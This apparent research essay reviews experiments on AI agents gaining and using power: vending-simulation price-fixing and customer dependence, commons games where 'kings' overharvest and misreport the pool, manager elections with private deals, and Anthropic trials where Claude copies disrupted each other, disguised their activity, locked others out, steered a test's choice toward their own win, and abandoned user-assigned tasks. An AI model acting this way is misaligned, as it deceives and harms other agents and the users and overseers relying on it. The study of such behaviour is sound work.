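It is unclear whether these tactics were profitable. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. But TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* says that Sol won despite paying $655 to customers over six runs, compared with $8.54 from Opus 5. The articles may describe different sets of runs. If Sol did win, the agent that pushed its rivals and customers hardest did not make the most money.

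Newer models did not always use these tactics more. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all used their position as suppliers to dictate a competitor's prices, but the later Opus 4.8 did not. It still fixed prices, though less often, but price-fixing is an agreement between rivals and doesn't put one of them in charge. Fable 5 then again planned to make a customer dependent on it. Differences in training are a likely reason, since ability alone would not explain why the tactic disappeared and then returned.

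Opus 4.8 also made less money, possibly because it lost track of its business rather than because it showed restraint. At its highest effort setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so its memory filled up sooner and the software had to condense it more than twice as often. It did poorly on another of Andon Labs' tests as well.

The Arena's prompt gives every agent a strong reason to beat the others, so its results fit the view that agents seek control as a means to an end. The results are weaker evidence about the role of ability, because the contestants are mostly leading models from different companies or generations, which differ in training as well as skill, and nobody has varied ability separately from training. A year-long contest between one large model and several small ones from the same family would better separate the effects of ability and training, particularly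 if another wholesaler opened halfway through and the small models could choose whether to switch.

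## Experiments where one agent is given authority

In Andon Labs' vending simulation, an agent has to make its rivals dependent on it before it can try to set their prices. In other experiments, the rules give one agent control from the start. The experimenters often run every agent on the same model, so that no agent is more capable than another. Any difference in behaviour must then come from the agent's position, the wording of its prompt or chance. These experiments show how an agent uses the control it is given and how the others react, but not how it would win control itself.

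The simplest example is the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and decides alone how much to give the other. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) points out that the recipient has no say, so the first player can't be giving in order to get something back. Two larger studies from 2026 use games in which a greedy agent can also hurt itself.

### Taking from a pool and paying into a fund

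In a common-pool game, players take from a shared resource that grows back. In a public-goods game, they pay into a shared fund, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. In both games, each player does best in the short run by letting the others take less or pay in more.

Suppose four agents share a pool of $120. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to $120. Each agent scores a third of what it takes plus a quarter of the total left. If all four take $15, they leave $60, each scores 20 points and the pool refills. If one agent takes $30 while the others take $15, it scores 21.25, which is 1.25 more, but the others drop to 16.25 and the next round starts with only $90. If all four take $30, each scores 10 and the pool stays empty.

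### A king over the commons

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested these rules on eleven language models, from small ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-27B to GPT-5, o3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. All four agents in a group ran on the same model. A game lasted up to twelve rounds and ended early if the agents left less than $12.

In the baseline game, four "citizens" choose at the same time and can each take up to $30 from a shared pool. In the other versions, adapted from an experiment with people, one agent moves last, after seeing what the other three took. This agent is either a "boss", with the same $30 limit as its workers, or a "king", which can take everything its peasants leave. In the final version, the king also announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose, and can lie about it.

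Borah ran each version five times per model. Combining the results for all eleven models gives these figures:

| Version | Games that lasted all 12 rounds, out of 55 | Average share of the remaining pool taken by the last mover |
|---|---|---|
| Four equal citizens | 52 | n/a |
| Boss with a $30 limit | 36 | 32% |
| King with no limit | 15 | 57% |
| King who can misreport the pool | 7 | 70% |

For comparison, if everyone took $15 from a full pool, the last mover would take 20% of what remained.

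The 55 games provide less evidence than 55 independent trials would, because Borah set the models to give their most likely answer each time, and in some conditions all five games came out the same. Results also differed greatly between models. Under a king with no limit, GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Flash kept the pool from running out in every game, while the kings run by Mistral-Large-3 and Gemma-3-27B emptied it in the first round. Gemini's king took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in only one of twelve rounds, while Gemini's peasants did so in every round.

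Some of the kings that took the most were playing badly. In one game, GPT-4o-mini's peasants left $78 in the pool and its king took $72, which earned the king 25.5 points and ended the game. If the king had taken $18, it would have earned 21 points and had a full pool in the next round. Twelve rounds like that would have earned it 252 points. An agent that wanted to keep its power would have kept the game going, so this is better evidence of short-sightedness than of a desire for power.

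GPT-4o's kings looked further ahead. In a typical game, the king took less than $20 in each round until the last, when it took about $75. Its stated reason was that there was no longer any need to consider sustainability. GPT-4o's peasants also switched to maximising their own score at the end. This is what one would expect if the agents were treating restraint as a means to an end.

Peasants sometimes took too much before the king did. Those running on o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 often reasoned that the king would take whatever they left, so they took the maximum themselves. Three peasants who do this leave only $30 of a full pool, so the king's right to take everything can ruin the pool before the king uses that right.

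A game can survive even when the boss takes much more than each worker. With GPT-5, every game under a boss lasted twelve rounds, but the boss took about $30 a round and each worker about $9. Together they took about $57, just under the $60 that a full pool can lose each round without shrinking. In such a round, the boss would score 25.75 points and each worker 18.75. These games count as successes in Borah's survival figures, although workers who regularly hold back because the boss won't are close to being dominated.

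The boss's limit did protect the pool. GPT-5's games lasted an average of 3.8 rounds under a king, who had no such limit. A company that lets one agent set the others' quotas could likewise cap the computing time that agent assigns itself. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), which puts agents in government roles under three regimes, also suggests that failures may depend more on the institution around a model than on the model alone.

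Borah compares the models with 19 people who played king in the original experiment and took $18.16 on average. In the first round, GPT-4o's kings took $17.40, Llama-3.3-70B's took $60 and GPT-4o-mini's took $72.60. But the people played only one round, so they had no future pool to protect, whereas the models had eleven more rounds to play. Most of the comparison's figures for what the peasants left are also smaller than those for what the king then took, so there is an error somewhere in it.

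### False announcements and reasoning tests

Borah checked the kings' announcements for six of the models and found that the kings misreported the pool in 108 of 115 rounds. The prompt told the king that its figure "does not need to match the true pool value", so this is weaker evidence of dishonesty than the count suggests. Most kings understated the pool, which encouraged the peasants to take less. A king can also lie to protect the pool. In one game, o3 announced $80 as king when the pool held $120, and then took nothing.

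For these six models, the option to lie did not significantly shorten games compared with an unlimited king who couldn't lie, but it made the payoffs less equal and increased the king's share.

Borah also gave the same six models 50 questions on each reasoning skill the game requires, including choosing a sustainable amount to take and spotting a false announcement. In the equal game, the five models that scored at least 86% on choosing a sustainable amount survived every round. The sixth, o4-mini, scored 82%, and its pool collapsed. The correlation between score and survival was 0.74, but it depends on that one model, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in eleven (p = 0.091).

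High test scores did not predict group survival when a king could misreport how much was in the pool. o4-mini spotted every false announcement in the test, but its groups lasted an average of only 1.2 rounds. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in every test question but took nearly everything when it was king.

Borah concludes that the dominant agent's behaviour, not poor reasoning, causes the collapses. One piece of evidence is a correlation of −0.93 between the share the leader took and how long the pool survived. Part of that correlation follows from the rules, since a king that takes almost everything ends the game. A model can also do well on separate questions and still plan badly during play, as GPT-4o-mini's king did. The tests do show that an agent with unlimited rights may know the sustainable amount and still take more.

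These experiments don't show whether greater ability makes a king take more. Most models did so well on the tests that their scores barely differed, and no king faced peasants running on a weaker model. Newer models weren't consistently better or worse. GPT-4o, from 2024, kept the pool alive under a king in all five games, while the newer GPT-5 failed in all five.

### A manager who can punish

A king in Borah's game can take what others leave but can't give them orders. The manager in Seyedin and colleagues' experiments comes closer to giving orders because it can punish others.

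In each round, five agents receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to contribute to a fund. The experimenters multiply the fund by 1.6 and share it equally, so an agent gets back only 0.32 tokens for each token it contributes. An agent that gives all 20 is 13.6 tokens worse off than if it had given nothing. But if everyone gives 20, each ends the round with 32.

The researchers tested six models from different companies in games of 20 rounds, adding institutions step by step. They counted contributing even one token as cooperation. When five copies of the same model played without messages or a manager, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always cooperated, though Claude and GPT-4o gave only about half of what they had. DeepSeek V3 cooperated 64% of the time, Grok 3 did so 16% of the time, and Qwen Plus never did. Letting agents send messages raised the average cooperation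 rate from 59% to 92%.

The manager sees what each agent contributed and can spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and 10 on rewards, all from its own earnings. Each token spent on punishment takes 3 from the target, and each token spent on reward gives the target 3. Spending 5 tokens to punish a worker therefore takes 15 from it, more than the 13.6 it saved by giving nothing. This means a manager can make free-riding unprofitable for two workers in a round, but not for three.

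Grok cooperated 16% of the time in groups with neither messages nor a manager, 95% with messages alone, and 100% with both messages and a manager who could punish. According to the paper's summary, the increase from 16% to 100% came once a manager could punish, but most of that increase also occurred with messages alone. Qwen cooperated 62% of the time with messages alone, and between 56% and 76% with a manager as well.

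Groups that mixed five different models provide a fairer test because they could exchange messages with or without a manager. With an elected manager, all six mixes reached 99–100% cooperation. Without one, cooperation was half a percentage point lower in the mix that left out Qwen and 9 to 19.5 points lower in the others. In every unmanaged mix containing both Qwen and Grok, the two had drifted towards contributing nothing by the last round. Having a manager therefore helped, mostly in groups that included Qwen, but each unmanaged mix played only two games.

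A manager may not need to use its power to get workers to cooperate. When the researchers put a manager from one model family over four workers from another, they recorded no punishments or rewards, yet the workers cooperated in at least 91% of cases. The threat of punishment may have been enough, or the messages may have produced most of the cooperation. The manager's model did affect how much workers gave. Claude workers contributed about 20 tokens under a Grok manager and 10 under a Qwen manager.

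### Leaders with no extra rights

A leader can change what a group does without being able to punish anyone or take a larger share. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) had agents harvest a shared resource for up to six rounds. The leader proposed a policy and reported on the harvest, but had the same harvesting rights as everyone else. The researchers gave leaders personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive.

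In groups of eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful, the resource lasted 1.9 rounds without a leader, 4.5 with an elected leader, and 5.8 with a permanent leader who cared about the group. With a permanent competitive leader, it lasted 1.1 rounds, and the leader took about 35 units a round when a sustainable share was about 6. Elections helped mainly by reducing the risk that a competitive leader would stay in power.

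Group-minded leaders don't help in every game. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), groups survived less often when the leader was more group-minded. The more self-interested leaders urged others to spend on keeping the colony alive, which also served the leaders' own interests. In both studies the researchers wrote the leader's values into the prompt, so the results are weak evidence about whether authority itself makes an agent greedier.

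### Why the first manager stays

Seyedin and colleagues held an election every five rounds. Groups in which every agent was the same model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48. All four changes were between Claude and Grok. The games lasted only 20 rounds, so the paper's description of the first manager staying in power indefinitely is based on a handful of elections per game at most.

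The manager may have used its position to keep its job. It speaks first, defending its record, and can promise rewards in private. But GPT-4o offered no such deals in the experiment on managers' pay, and its groups kept their managers too. Deals were also unreliable, with the two sides keeping only 18% of those the researchers could trace from start to finish.

Paying the manager made agents campaign harder. When the manager received a salary of 5 tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began offering private deals, and Qwen offered them more than twice as often. When the manager had to pay 3 tokens a round, agents offered deals less often. This suggests that agents wanted the job for the salary. It is less clear why Claude and Qwen also offered deals when there was no salary. They may have expected to earn more by getting others to contribute, or they may have been acting like candidates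 because the prompt asked for a campaign speech.

The other possibility is that voters deferred to whoever was already in charge. The votes were spread over several candidates, so most agents weren't loyal to the manager, but a manager can win with little support. If all five agents voted for themselves, a random tie-break would keep the manager in charge one time in five. If one of the other four voted for the manager instead, the manager would win with two votes, against one for each of the remaining three. The results could therefore come from one deferential voter and three challengers who voted for themselves.

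*Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this mixture. Two agents discussed which of two pieces of writing was better. In one experiment, the researchers kept the conversation the same and changed only the second agent's label. With GPT-4o on one set of texts, the second agent agreed with the first agent's opening choice 91% of the time when both were labelled "General Public", but only 54% of the time when the second was labelled "Judge". Agents with authority labels stuck to their own views, while ordinary agents were flexible. Labels suggesting expertise or personal respect had more influence than those suggesting formal office.

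*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that less capable models also defer to more capable ones when no one has assigned either a status, and that changing the models' status did not reverse this. Equally capable models differed in how much they deferred only when they were given an explicit status. Agents in a single-model group are equally capable, so a manager's title may matter more there than in a group with a wide ability gap.

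But voters in a single-model group also have little reason to change managers, because every challenger runs on the same model and will probably manage similarly. When candidates differ, models can tell them apart. In Faulkner and colleagues' elections, group-minded candidates did well and competitive ones often got no votes. Leaders also change when voters want different things. In *LLM Economist* (2025), 100 agents elected someone to set their taxes and replaced that agent almost every year. In a group of three, two agents kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off.

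Incumbents had an advantage in the 27 elections, but that doesn't show that managers try to stay in power. Researchers could separate the explanations by choosing a manager by lottery just before a vote. The manager would have no time to use the position, so if voters still kept the manager, they would be deferring to the position itself. A run-off between the top two candidates would also keep challengers from losing because they split the vote.

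### The word "king"

The difference between Borah's bosses and kings is hard to interpret because both the title and the limit on what the agent can take change. The word "king" in a prompt might itself lead a model to act like the greedy kings of human stories.

Borah also ran a version with neutral words, in which the king became "Agent D" and the peasants "Agent A". If the word "king" had made the models take more, Agent D should have taken less than the king, but it took slightly more. GPT-4o-mini took 98.3% of what remained as Agent D and 96.1% as king, and every game still collapsed. GPT-4o took 30.0% as Agent D and 29.7% as king, and every game still lasted twelve rounds. For these two models, the right to move last and take everything seems to have mattered far more than the title.

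The check covered only two of the eleven models and one of the three unequal games. Borah chose these two models because one did very well and the other very badly. Wording might have more effect on a model such as o3, whose results varied widely from game to game. The original prompt gave the king a "sovereign right" to take any amount, and Borah doesn't say whether that phrase stayed in for the check.

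In other games, changing the wording has sometimes changed the outcome. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on the prisoner's dilemma. The larger ones nearly always cooperated when the choices were called Cooperate and Defect. When the choices were called Circle and Square, all four models mixed them erratically. By contrast, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reworded a public-goods game as a community project and found no significant change in the main pattern. Llama still cooperated and o1-mini still tended to free-ride, though each model played the reworded version only once.

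Seyedin and colleagues told agents that the other players were human or AI, and in another experiment revealed which models they were, but neither made much difference. They don't report a version without the word "manager" and the language of elections. A neutral prompt could say that one agent may add or subtract tokens, and ask the group every five rounds to name the agent who will do this next. If the first agent still kept the role, political language could not be the reason.

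Another useful test, which Borah does not report, would keep the title "king" but remove the power. The king could choose at the same time as the peasants and have the same $30 limit. If the king still took more than the peasants did, the title would have to be the cause, because the rules would give the king no advantage.

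## Conflict and leadership among equal agents

An experiment's rules can give an AI agent power by making it a king or manager. An experiment can also start with agents of equal ability and give none of them a title or special rights. If some of them still end up yielding to others, dominance requires neither a difference in ability nor assigned authority.

### Six agents playing Chicken

Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Groups of six agents repeatedly played Chicken, the hawk-dove game from the earlier comparison with animals. In each round, the agents formed three random pairs. Each agent saw only who its opponent was, then played hawk or dove. A hawk does best against a dove and worst against another hawk.

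The researchers trained every agent with the same standard algorithm and gave each its own neural network. They used no human text in training and did not reward rank itself. They split the agents into 300 groups, and each agent played only against members of its own group.

Rachum and colleagues measured how aggressive one agent was towards another by how often it played hawk when they met. If A plays hawk in 95% of its meetings with B, and B does so in 5%, the difference is 90 percentage points. A dominates B if the difference is above a chosen threshold.

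The groups settled into hierarchies in which one agent of a pair regularly played hawk and the other gave way. A small chance difference between two agents is enough to start this. With the payoffs used earlier for the hawk-dove game, playing hawk gives a higher payoff than playing dove whenever the opponent plays hawk less than half the time. Suppose that early in training, A happens to play hawk against B 55% of the time, while B plays it against A 45% of the time. A can then increase its payoff by playing hawk more often, and B can increase its own by playing hawk less often, so each round of training widens the gap.

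Which agents became dominant was arbitrary. The 300 groups formed 248 different hierarchies, and even the most common ones appeared in only three groups. A group of six agents has 15 pairs, so there are 32,768 possible patterns of who dominates whom. Only 720 of these, or about 2%, are rankings without cycles, but 231 of the 248 hierarchies were such rankings, so the outcomes in different pairs were not independent. This is probably because an agent uses one network against all its opponents, so success against one makes it bolder against the next.

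The groups that formed straight rankings seem to have formed one of the 720 possible rankings at random. If each of the 17 hierarchies with cycles appeared in just one group, the other 283 groups formed straight rankings. Picking a ranking at random 283 times would produce about 234 different rankings on average, close to the actual 231.

### Recognising and replacing opponents

The lopsided relations between agents depended on the agents knowing whom they were facing. In another test, Rachum and colleagues sometimes replaced the opponent's identity number with a random one, and the more often they did this, the less lopsided the relations became. This suggests a simple precaution for the ticket agents. If the company's software hides which agent is asking for an hour of computing time, the others can't learn to defer to that agent in particular.

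The hierarchies could also persist after most of their members were replaced. The researchers took two agents from a settled group and put them with four untrained newcomers, which took over the missing agents' identity numbers. The newcomers' relations with one another matched those of the agents they replaced, with a median match of 80%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

A veteran keeps playing dove against the identity numbers that used to outrank it and hawk against those that used to yield. A newcomer learns to play hawk if both veterans give way to it, and dove if neither does. These habits may carry over to games between newcomers. If newcomers ranked themselves only by how many veterans gave way to them, and settled ties by chance, they would match a straight ranking 75% of the time on average. This process could therefore account for most of the result, without the veterans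 deliberately teaching the newcomers anything.

Rachum and colleagues also found similarities between the agents' hierarchies and those of captive hens and mice. The similarity to mice is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the agents' learning rate to maximize it.

### No human ancestors or human text

Dominance, in the sense of learned deference, was already known in animals, but they evolved, as humans did. These agents developed it with no evolutionary history, hormones or human examples to copy, so it is not specific to humans or other animals. LeCun's claim is about the wish to dominate, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the agents had such a wish, so the experiment does not refute him. It does count against inferring that AI agents won't form hierarchies from the fact that they lack this wish.

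Agüera y Arcas doubts that his account of animal hierarchies extends to AI agents, which don't want food, mates or status. But the game gave the six agents something else to fight over.

However, the game made hierarchy likely. It has two stable outcomes for each pair, and each favours one agent. The agents could not leave, and they could not take turns because they saw only the opponent's identity number and had no record of who gave way last time. The dominant agent got little beyond a better reward, as it could not take away its opponent's future choices or use its winnings to get stronger. In preliminary tests with faster learning, agents held a rank for a while and then moved to another.

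Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) found a similar pattern in movement. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, they trained two agents to cross a grid. Each agent received a reward for reaching the far side, a large penalty for colliding and a small penalty for each moment of delay. Their starting positions were symmetrical, but one agent learned to go straight while the other stepped aside or waited. The agent that happened to find the reward first became the one that went straight. The paper does not report how many times they repeated the training, so it is unclear how reliable the pattern is.

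### Copies that can't tell themselves apart

Copies of one language model often have the opposite problem, because they have trouble taking different roles. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues had thirteen models play single rounds of various games against copies of themselves. The copies could not exchange messages, and each was told that the other player was the same model. They tended to do well in games where both players gain by choosing the same action. In a game where both gain by choosing different actions, several of the smaller models scored close to the worst possible result, because two copies reasoning in the same way kept making the same choice.

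Most models scored near the standard game-theory benchmark in Chicken. Two commercial models scored much higher, but that doesn't show that one copy dominated the other, because the score counts only the players' combined reward and two copies that both give way can also score well.

Labelling one copy the leader doesn't necessarily help the copies coordinate. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, gave two agents eight balls to collect in ten moves. If both agents reached for the same ball at the same moment, neither got it. With the randomness in their answers switched off, the agents never finished, even when one was labelled "Leader" and the other "Follower". Neither label specified which balls an agent should take. The researchers then prompted agents to work out a division of labour from the scene and their roles. Across a wider set of tasks, these agents succeeded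 99.6% of the time, compared with 71.1% for agents that tried to predict each other's moves.

Job titles have more effect when agents see each other's answers. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, two copies of a small GPT-4.1 model rated film reviews, then saw each other's ratings and could revise their own. The copy introduced as a junior trainee moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials, compared with 24% for the copy introduced as a senior expert and team leader. But an agent loses nothing by changing its opinion about a film, so this is closer to influence than to dominance.

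Similar agents can also interfere with each other without any of them gaining an advantage. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them chose the same name for their working copy of the code. In another, agents that managed job queues on a system with limited capacity flooded it with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

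### Three copies and one codebase

Anthropic also gave three copies of one model tasks that they could not all complete. Each copy had to convert the same Python program into a different programming language, and at first none of them knew about the others. Each episode lasted four hours, and the researchers ran 120 episodes for each of several Claude models.

All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They disrupted one another's work, disguised their own activity and cut off one another's access. The researchers sorted the outcomes into four groups:

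- **Force.** One agent locks the others out.
- **Passivity.** All but one of the agents refuse to continue.
- **Truce.** All the agents agree on a way to end the conflict, for instance by standing down.
- **No settlement.** The conflict is still going on after four hours.

Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the successful episodes, agents left notes apologising, removed their harmful code, explained that they had conflicting instructions and asked for a human to step in.

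Agents may use force against each other even if none of them wants power over the others. Suppose two equally able ticket agents can each lock the other out. If neither does, each gets 5 points of work done. If only one does, it gets 4, because locking the other out takes time, and its victim gets nothing. If both try, each has an even chance of being first, so each averages 2. Both do best if neither tries, but an agent that thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the other will try does better by trying too.

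Anthropic's agents had a harder problem, since only one of them could finish its task. The calculation still shows why it matters whether an agent interprets a disruption as hostility or as another agent following its instructions. One message explaining those instructions could lower the suspected chance of attack enough to make peace the better choice.

The results support both sides of the debate about intelligence and control. Agents reached a truce in 98% of episodes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that highly capable agents will keep any control they can get. Mythos 5 agents could have kept fighting for four hours but almost never did. In some episodes, an agent that had already won by force restored the others' access and made peace.

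But those same episodes show that an agent can take control without being more capable than the others. Anthropic reports that its Mythos-class models, which include Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, often locked the other agents out before settling the conflict productively. An episode in which one agent shuts out two equals and later relents can still count as a truce, so the 98% doesn't mean that agents rarely took control. Even a temporary lockout can do harm, since a ticket agent that loses access for an hour may miss its deadline even if the conflict is later settled.

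According to Anthropic, more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action more quickly. It concludes that sociability and other capabilities vary independently. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that greater capability doesn't guarantee sociability, because it compared just a few models from one company, and they differed in training as well as in ability. Anthropic also suspects that agents settle conflicts better when they consider what others are thinking, and it attributes the worst escalation by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to their failure to consider others' goals. Considering what others are thinking is itself an ability, so at least one kind of ability may help agents settle conflicts.

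Every agent in an episode ran on the same model, so the study doesn't show how a strong agent would treat a weak one. A weak agent might take longer to suggest a truce, or might have no threat to make if the strong one refused.

### Why one equal agent leads

When one of several equally capable agents ends up leading, something other than ability must explain it. There are four possible explanations, and more than one can apply at once.

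A convention is a rule that each agent follows because the others do. The hierarchies in the Chicken experiment are conventions, because a different ranking would have worked equally well. Language models can develop conventions too. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) cites an experiment by Ashery and colleagues in which groups of identical models spontaneously converged on shared names. The agents that divided up the balls also needed a shared way of interpreting their roles.

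Agents that arrive first can have a lasting effect if others build on their work. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) studied groups of 8 to 512 agents that shared the same model, prompt and tools. Suggestions that got attention early went on to get more. In the simplest version of this process, a suggestion with four responses is four times as likely to get the next response as a suggestion with one. In the largest groups, the most active tenth of the working agents accounted for about 34% of the effort.

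This is some evidence that an early start can produce an elite among equals, but not that the elite controlled anyone. The elite agents did more of the work, and their suggestions got more responses. Some groups also had a fixed structure, such as a star with one agent at the centre, so their agents did not all have equal positions. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) reports that copies of one model appeared to form an early kind of hierarchy, but acknowledges that the ranking the experimenters had shown them might have created it.

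An early lead doesn't always last. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), agents that organised themselves invented new roles for each task instead of settling into fixed positions. A group of eight used 5,006 different role names over the experiment. When the groups grew from 4 agents to 64, their hierarchies deepened only from one level to two.

A larger budget can also make an agent a leader. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, one of about 1,200 agents on a shared message board sent roughly 10% of all task assignments while it was active. That agent had a much larger remaining budget than the agent that started the board, so it was not clearly a leader among equals. An agent that can keep running for days has time to plan other agents' work and collect the results. In the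 ticket example, two copies of the same model would be equally able, but the one with more computing time left would be the better choice to manage a long project.

Developers train language models to be helpful and follow instructions, and a model may carry this habit over to requests from other agents. This would explain why some agents follow, but not why a particular agent leads. If every agent tends to do what it is asked, the first to assign tasks may become the leader simply because no other agent has done so yet, and helpfulness would then make it more important which agent starts first.

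Experimenters could separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time:

| Explanation | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Convention | Swapping the names or labels that the agents' rule refers to changes the leader |
| Arriving first | Starting the agents in a different order changes the leader |
| Larger budget | Moving the extra budget to another agent changes the leader |
| Trained helpfulness | Agents with less of this training follow any leader less readily |

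Appointing a leader may not change much. When Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game, one prompt made an agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. Another assigned types of teams, and a third just told agents to form teams and work together. The choice of prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad.

Knowing more doesn't reliably make an agent influential among equals either. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four discussed a decision such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew pointed to the wrong option, but individual agents also had facts that pointed to the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with only 17–36% for other models' groups. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. In most groups, then, the agents with the decisive facts either didn't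 press them hard enough or couldn't persuade the rest.

### Following a leader and yielding to one

Some tests of leadership involve no conflict. *AgentsNet* (2025) includes a task in which agents exchange messages and then each answer whether they are the leader. The group succeeds if exactly one says yes. The leader gains nothing at the others' expense, so the test measures whether agents can agree on a leader.

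*Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) measures an agent's leadership as, roughly, how much the other agents' actions respond to its situation, minus how much its own actions respond to theirs. The lead vehicle in a convoy would score highly because the others brake when it brakes. But this measure can't show whether the others follow because following helps them or because they would suffer if they didn't.

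Dominance becomes visible when agents' interests diverge and a follower refuses to give way. In Rachum and colleagues' game, a subordinate that stops yielding faces an aggressive opponent and gets the lowest reward, whereas a vehicle that leaves a convoy may lose nothing. Equal agents can also coordinate closely without a dominant agent. Anthropic had 45 agents with identical prompts search software for security flaws. They shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings and learned to specialise, although a separate agent made the final decision about each finding. In a pricing game, between three and eight agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

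In several of the Mythos 5 episodes, accepted coordination is harder to distinguish from control. The three agents with incompatible tasks agreed to hold a tournament that would compare how well the program ran in each language and let the winner keep the codebase. In one case, the agent working in Rust proposed an objective test and reasoned that Rust would probably win it. It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others and warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript gave up the codebase.

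The losers had agreed to the contest and accepted the result, so this was not dominance. But the Rust agent had influenced the choice of test in its own favour, which is a form of agenda control. The losers also gave up tasks their users had assigned, and those users had not agreed to a tournament. If the same agent kept choosing the tests in later disputes, and the others learned that objecting would get them locked out, the arrangement would become dominance, even though it began with their consent.
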